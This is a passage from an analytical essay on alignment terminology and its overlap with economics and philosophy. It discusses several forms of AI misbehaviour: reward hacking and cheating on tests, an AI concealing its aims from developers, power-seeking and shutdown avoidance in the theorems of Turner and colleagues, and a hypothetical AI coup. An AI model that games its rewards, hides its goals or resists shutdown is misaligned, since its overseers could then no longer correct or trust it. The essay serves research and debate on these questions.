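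He also asked language models to judge whether a summary was supported by the article it summarised. Their judgments correlated with people's at 0.42 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 for an older model built for the purpose. The older model had the advantage of training on the same kind of data.

Some of the losses described in earlier sections are clearer. Language researchers already had the random-weights control that autoencoder researchers needed, and economists already had a way to infer rewards that was faster than solving the whole problem after every guess about the rewards.

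In other cases, the older work had examples but no general remedy. *Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, points out that Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko won the American championship of a war game in 1981 and 1982 by exploiting a loophole in the rules. It also cites a 1998 reinforcement learning experiment in which a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles, because it earned reward for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away. The formula Ng, Harada and Russell published the next year fixes this by making the cyclist lose as much for moving away as it gains for moving closer. But it assumes that the designer's main objective is correct, and alignment researchers worry mostly about objectives that are wrong.

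Economists have also come close to an answer that alignment researchers need. The UK government's AI Security Institute poses alignment problems to other fields through its Alignment Project. One part of the project's research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, discusses a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. He showed that an employer who doesn't know everything her worker could do guarantees herself the most by paying him a fixed share of the output.

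In the gold mine example, hard work costs the worker 10 and yields 1,500 on average. If he receives 10% of the gold, hard work leaves him with 150 − 10 = 140. He will choose another method only if it leaves him with at least 140, so it must yield at least 1,400 on average. The employer keeps 90%, so she is guaranteed at least 1,260 on average, whatever other methods he knows.

But the guarantee covers only the gold. A worker who pulls out the mine's supports may find more gold and still ruin a mine worth 50,000. As UK AISI notes, Carroll's result assumes that no available action could severely harm the principal. Alignment researchers can't assume this, so reading Carroll sooner would have given them a useful method but not a solution. Carlier and Davidson's search of the agency literature also didn't settle the dispute between Christiano and Hanson.

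A second problem on the agenda is what an AI system will choose to reveal. Economists have detailed models of a sender who tries to influence a receiver, but they usually treat the sender's aims as fixed. Developers can change an AI system's aims in response to what it reveals, so a system that knows this may have a reason to conceal its aims.

### Why people miss the older work

Differences in vocabulary make older work hard to find. Somebody who searches for "sandbagging" is unlikely to find papers on Soviet production targets, because economists call the problem the ratchet effect. A researcher has to suspect that the older field exists before a keyword search can find it. There is also far more work than alignment researchers can read. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites an estimate that about 400 people worked full-time on existential risk from AI, while researchers published hundreds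 of thousands of papers on AI in English between 2010 and 2020.

Where people publish affects who might correct them. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 97.1% were at conferences on machine learning and language processing. The other 63 were at three ethics venues. The study covered only these venues, so it can't show how many safety papers appear in economics or philosophy journals. Still, an economist is unlikely to referee a paper at a machine-learning conference. Anyone can point out a precedent on the forums, but only people who already read them will do so.

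Close social ties can make the problem worse. Casper noted that most interpretability research for AI safety came from a few places, and that personal relationships and the Alignment Forum linked the researchers. People who learn an idea from colleagues also learn the name those colleagues use, and have little reason to look for other names.

Incentives matter too, but forum karma can't be the whole explanation, because peer-reviewed work has the same gaps. Gehrmann points out that OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, did not cite earlier work on using reinforcement learning to generate text. Researchers in translation and summarisation had already found that optimising a metric could produce high-scoring text that wasn't fluent. Reviewers can ask for a missing citation only if they know the other literature, and conference reviewers usually work in the same field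 as the authors.

### Remedies

One remedy is a shared dictionary. A contributor to Arepo's thread warned that the planned spreadsheet would almost inevitably go out of date and recommended a wiki, which doesn't depend on a single editor. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) offers a common notation for studying how similarly two systems, such as a brain and a neural network, represent the same things. It describes studies from neuroscience, cognitive science and machine learning in the same terms, so readers can compare their methods as well as their names. Readers may wrongly assume that "representational alignment" refers to making AI systems pursue people's aims.

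*Unintentional AI safety research* proposes searching technical papers systematically for results that bear on safety. It considers hiring experts, but thinks there are too few, and asking the public, but expects too many bad tips, as on a police tip line. The third option is to train a language model to find relevant papers and explain why they matter, with researchers checking its reports. The post doubted that language models could understand research well enough, but that doubt is weaker now that these models have found published solutions to Erdős problems.

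Gehrmann recommends testing new methods on the benchmarks of both fields. This takes less work than reading both literatures, and it can reveal a missed result even when nobody knows what the other field calls it. He opposes merging the fields, because a few shared benchmarks could then determine what everybody optimises. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also prefer shared problems to a single community, partly so that separate groups can keep pursuing independent lines of research.

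The Alignment Project leaves much of the translation to the people who pose the problems. An economist doesn't need to know the forums' vocabulary to understand a request to find the best contract when the agent might have a catastrophic option. The agenda names the closest economic result and the assumption in it that fails, and recommends Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper on incomplete contracts as an introduction. This works only for connections that somebody has already noticed, because whoever writes an agenda has to know which field's researchers to ask.

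## When a new name adds content

A dictionary can show that a new term has an older counterpart, but people still have to decide whether to keep the new term. Philosophers have methods for judging replacement concepts and for telling whether a disagreement is only about words.

### Carnap's requirements and Chalmers's test

Rudolf Carnap spent much of his career replacing vague concepts with more exact ones, a practice he called explication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he wanted the replacement to be more exact than the original, similar enough to serve the same purposes, and fruitful, meaning that it helps people state laws or connects with established theories. If several candidates do this equally well, the simplest is best. All four requirements are matters of degree, and they can conflict. Biologists gave up some similarity when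 they stopped counting whales as fish, because the narrower concept was more useful to them.

Explication can also split one word into several. A scientist who says that evidence confirms a hypothesis may mean that the hypothesis is now probable, or only that it is more probable than before. A test result that raises the probability of an illness from 30% to 60% confirms the illness in the second sense, but not in the first if the threshold for "probable" is 90%. Carnap admitted that he had confused the two senses in parts of his book.

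The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept doesn't solve the original problem and only changes the subject. Carnap answered that vague wording had created many of the problems. Both can be right, so it is worth asking whether the original problem remains under each new definition.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), gives a test for whether a dispute is only about words. The two sides stop using the disputed term and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. If there is one, the dispute is at least partly about facts. People who argue about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer will still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck, but people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to disagree about. The test can fail for very basic words. If a language's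 only moral word were "good", banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement.

When two people define a word differently, Chalmers suggests replacing it with two numbered words, such as "freedom₁" for doing what one wants and "freedom₂" for being the ultimate source of one's choices. They may then find that they agree about both. Yudkowsky recommended much the same exercise on his blog in 2008, naming it after the party game Taboo, so the alignment community's version came first. The translation test differs from Chalmers's in comparing two vocabularies rather than two people.

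### The case for coining

The argument for new terms can be set out as follows:

1. An established vocabulary carries assumptions that can make a new problem hard to state.
2. Forcing a young idea into that vocabulary too early can damage it.
3. A good name brings an idea to people who would otherwise never meet it.
4. Alignment researchers should therefore sometimes coin a term and develop the idea before translating it.

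Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues for the first two premises in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026). He uses "ontology" to mean the basic concepts a community thinks with. He recalls that machine-learning researchers used to be puzzled by the idea of giving an AI system instructions in ordinary language, since they expected designers to set goals through a reward function. He says they were also puzzled by situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. In his view, the alignment community's concepts have since won out because they describe language models better.

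This is good evidence that machine learning lacked the concepts, but other fields already had them. Aviation safety researchers were already studying pilots' "situation awareness" in the 1980s, and psychologists had long worried about volunteers who guess an experiment's purpose and behave accordingly. The first premise therefore supports looking beyond machine learning for a term, which might be new or might come from another field.

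Ngo's example for the second premise is goal misgeneralization. He thinks the term wasted time because it implies there is a correct way to generalise, when the real difficulty is that nobody has defined one. He now thinks less of his own paper *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, whose main aim was to translate alignment concepts for machine-learning researchers. But he is less sure about "out-of-context reasoning", a term that seems to have helped Owain Evans and others design useful experiments. He also grants that machine-learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise and better read. His examples are mostly personal judgments about which research turned out well, so they don't show that early translation usually does harm.

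In the comments, Leo Gao, who led the study of overoptimised reward models, agreed with part of this. He said OpenAI had put alignment into machine-learning terms in its work on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, so that more researchers could contribute, but that this hadn't worked out. He rejected one of the newer vocabularies that Ngo praises, however, which describes a language model by the characters, or personas, it can adopt. Gao called this work unfalsifiable and doubted that it had produced anything of value.

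Ngo also thinks that many alignment terms, including "scheming", are now too vague for clear thinking. Bronson Schoen replied that researchers don't treat scheming as all or nothing, and that they can use a working concept without first settling what "alignment" means. Schoen is right about this, since a definition only has to be exact enough for the experiment at hand. Carnap also thought a concept could stay vague until someone needed more precision.

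A new name can help an idea spread, but that doesn't show that the name added content. The "optimizer's curse" spread while Gelman's overlapping analysis, under a duller title, was almost ignored. "Tai's formula" also spread, although it was the trapezoidal rule under a new name.

### Suggestive names

Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher, argued against suggestive names in 2024. He drew on a 1976 memo by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained that programmers named parts of their programs "understand" or "goal" and then believed their own labels. McDermott advised them to call such a part G0034 and see whether they could convince anyone that it understood something.

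Turner's main example is "reward", which in reinforcement learning is only a number. The everyday meaning suggests something the system wants, which makes it easy to conclude that a capable system will try to get as much reward as possible, perhaps by seizing control of the computer that issues it. Turner thought that much of the case for expecting accidents from advanced AI depended on word games like this.

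Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disagreed with Turner, and the two discussed a detailed scenario by Ajeya Cotra in which an AI system ends up staging a coup to maximise its reward. Greenblatt said the argument would still stand if one replaced "reward" with a phrase meaning "whatever led to reinforcement in training". Turner thought that without the word it would be harder to justify singling out that goal from the many a system might learn. They had in effect applied Chalmers's test, and a real disagreement about how training shapes goals remained. That counts against Turner's claim that this argument rests on wording, though he may still be right that the wording makes it sound stronger than it is.

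Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt had criticised the same habit across machine learning in 2018. They objected to names such as "thought vectors", which suggest human abilities that nobody has tested for, and to giving existing technical terms new meanings. In signal processing, for example, "deconvolution" means undoing a convolution, but deep-learning researchers also used it for a different operation. One of Turner's readers pointed out that most of the names on his list came from academic researchers, so the forums' mistake was to accept them uncritically.

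Avoiding such names altogether means using long, careful phrases, which are hard to keep in mind. John Wentworth suggested asking for a typical example whenever someone uses a vague term, then checking each step of the argument against the example.

### Moloch

In 2014 the blogger Scott Alexander used Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children, as a name for situations in which competition leads everyone to an outcome that nobody wants. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's unfiltered waste costs every farm $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month, so if all the farms use filters, each earns $700. A farm that switches its filter off saves $300 and loses $1, whatever the others do, so they all switch off and earn nothing.

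Another example is an imaginary country where everybody must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and must kill anyone who disobeys or fails to enforce the rules. Nobody dares to stop alone. But if everybody stopped on the same day, nobody would have a reason to start again, so agreeing on a date might be enough. The fish farms, however, would break such an agreement at once, so they need inspections and fines.

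Economists treat these as different problems. The fish farms have only one stable outcome, while the country has at least two. In Arepo's thread, contributors proposed translating "Moloch" as "coordination trap" or "coordination failure due to positional arms race", and each phrase fits some of Alexander's examples better than others. One contributor described the core idea as the claim that a stable outcome can be worse for everybody than some other outcome. He or she called this almost trivial, but thought Alexander taught it better. Another said the term would add something if it usefully joined previously separate fields.

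If we ban the word "Moloch", nobody in the thread seems to disagree about how the games work. The open question is whether studying arms races, overfishing and bad institutions together teaches anything that studying them separately doesn't. Alexander's essay collects the cases memorably but offers no result that applies to all of them. By Carnap's standards, "Moloch" is less exact than the terms it would replace, because it doesn't distinguish between cases that need different remedies.

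### Instrumental convergence

"Instrumental convergence" is a stronger example of a new name that added content. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. In 2012 Nick Bostrom turned this into the general thesis that some things, such as survival, money and better technology, would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

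John Rawls had a similar idea in 1971. His primary goods, which include liberties, opportunities and income, are things that a rational person wants whatever else she wants. In 1979 the economist David Kreps studied the preference for flexibility. A diner who doesn't know what she will feel like eating tomorrow would rather book a restaurant that serves both fish and steak than one that serves only steak. Kreps showed that, under certain axioms, such a person behaves as if she valued each menu by how much she would enjoy her favorite dish on it, averaged over her possible future tastes. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin and colleagues defined an agent's empowerment as how much its actions can influence what it later senses. An agent that can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable outcomes has an empowerment of log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

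Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at a conference in 2021, tried to prove a version of Bostrom's thesis. They defined the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward an agent can expect from *s* onwards, and the average is over possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction converts the total into an amount per step. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state that offers a lasting choice between two places has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

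The main result comes from a counting argument. Suppose a robot can either shut down permanently or go to a workshop, from which it can reach any of three places and stay there. It tries only to maximize its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign any four different rewards to shutdown and the three places. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the robot does best by staying on.

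Swapping two rewards proves the general claim. If a reward function makes shutdown best, exchanging its rewards for shutdown and the first place produces a function that makes staying on best. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so at least half of the reshuffled versions favour staying on. With three places, each has three partners, and the bound rises to three quarters. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves this stronger bound for a similar toy environment, and speculates that only one in a million reward functions might make it best for Pac-Man to die at once.

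The formula for POWER averages a maximum, as Kreps's does, but Kreps's diner doesn't know her own future tastes, so she values options as such. The robot knows its reward function exactly, though its observers don't, and it goes to the workshop only if its favourite place is there. The new part is the claim about what most goals have in common, proved for agents that have no preference for flexibility.

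The theorem assumes a finite world, an agent that always acts optimally, and rewards attached to states. "Most" refers to a count of reward functions, not the probability that developers will produce one. A developer who wants a robot to shut down when asked will deliberately choose one of the 6 assignments. The count is more worrying if she never thought about shutdown, because then nothing ties the highest reward to shutting down. Staying switched on also counts as power here, though it is very different from taking power over people.

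The philosopher David Thorstad makes that gap explicit in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) by separating three claims: power would help with many goals, many intelligent agents would probably pursue it, and they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that the theorems don't establish the third claim, which arguments for catastrophe need.

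He is right that the claims differ, but part of his reassurance is weak. When he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours for research. This shows that the model could give the right answer, but good answers don't guarantee good behaviour. In METR's tests, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks it could have attempted honestly.

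In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the thesis but thinks it may predict little, because often nobody can say which option gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. A laboratory and a newspaper, for example, each make possible things that the other doesn't. He adds that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the case that worries people most.

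Turner came to think that his 2021 paper strongly encouraged the mistake he had found in the word "reward", by treating reward as what a trained system aims at, and he added disclaimers to it. The sequel drops the assumption of optimal behaviour and requires only that changing a setting, such as the goal, can redirect the agent to other outcomes. Turner thinks the sequel is more likely to apply to real systems, but he hesitated to publicise it in case it reinforced misleading ideas about utility maximisation. On the forums, a critic said that the first theorem describes what one would find by picking agents from the whole collection, rather than what any particular trained agent will do.

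### Signs that a term has earned its place

A new name most clearly adds content when it comes with a theorem that the older field didn't have. Logical induction meets this standard, and so does the power-seeking theorem, within its assumptions. But a theorem supports claims only about the exact concept it uses. Strawson's objection applies to anyone who proves something about keeping options open and then presents it as a result about world domination.

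An experiment can also justify a new term if the older term predicts a different result. Someone could give an AI system a clear goal, then offer it a resource that can't help with that goal in exchange for a small sacrifice. A system with a general preference for flexibility might accept the trade, but one that wants resources only as a means to its goal won't.

Adoption by specialists in the older field is the strongest evidence that a new name adds content when they know the existing terms and still choose the new one. Thorstad and Tarsney both use "instrumental convergence", although one of them uses it to argue against the idea. "Moloch" has been adopted less readily. Stuart Armstrong found the idea very interesting and hoped to research it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but he assumed the project would need a more respectable name.
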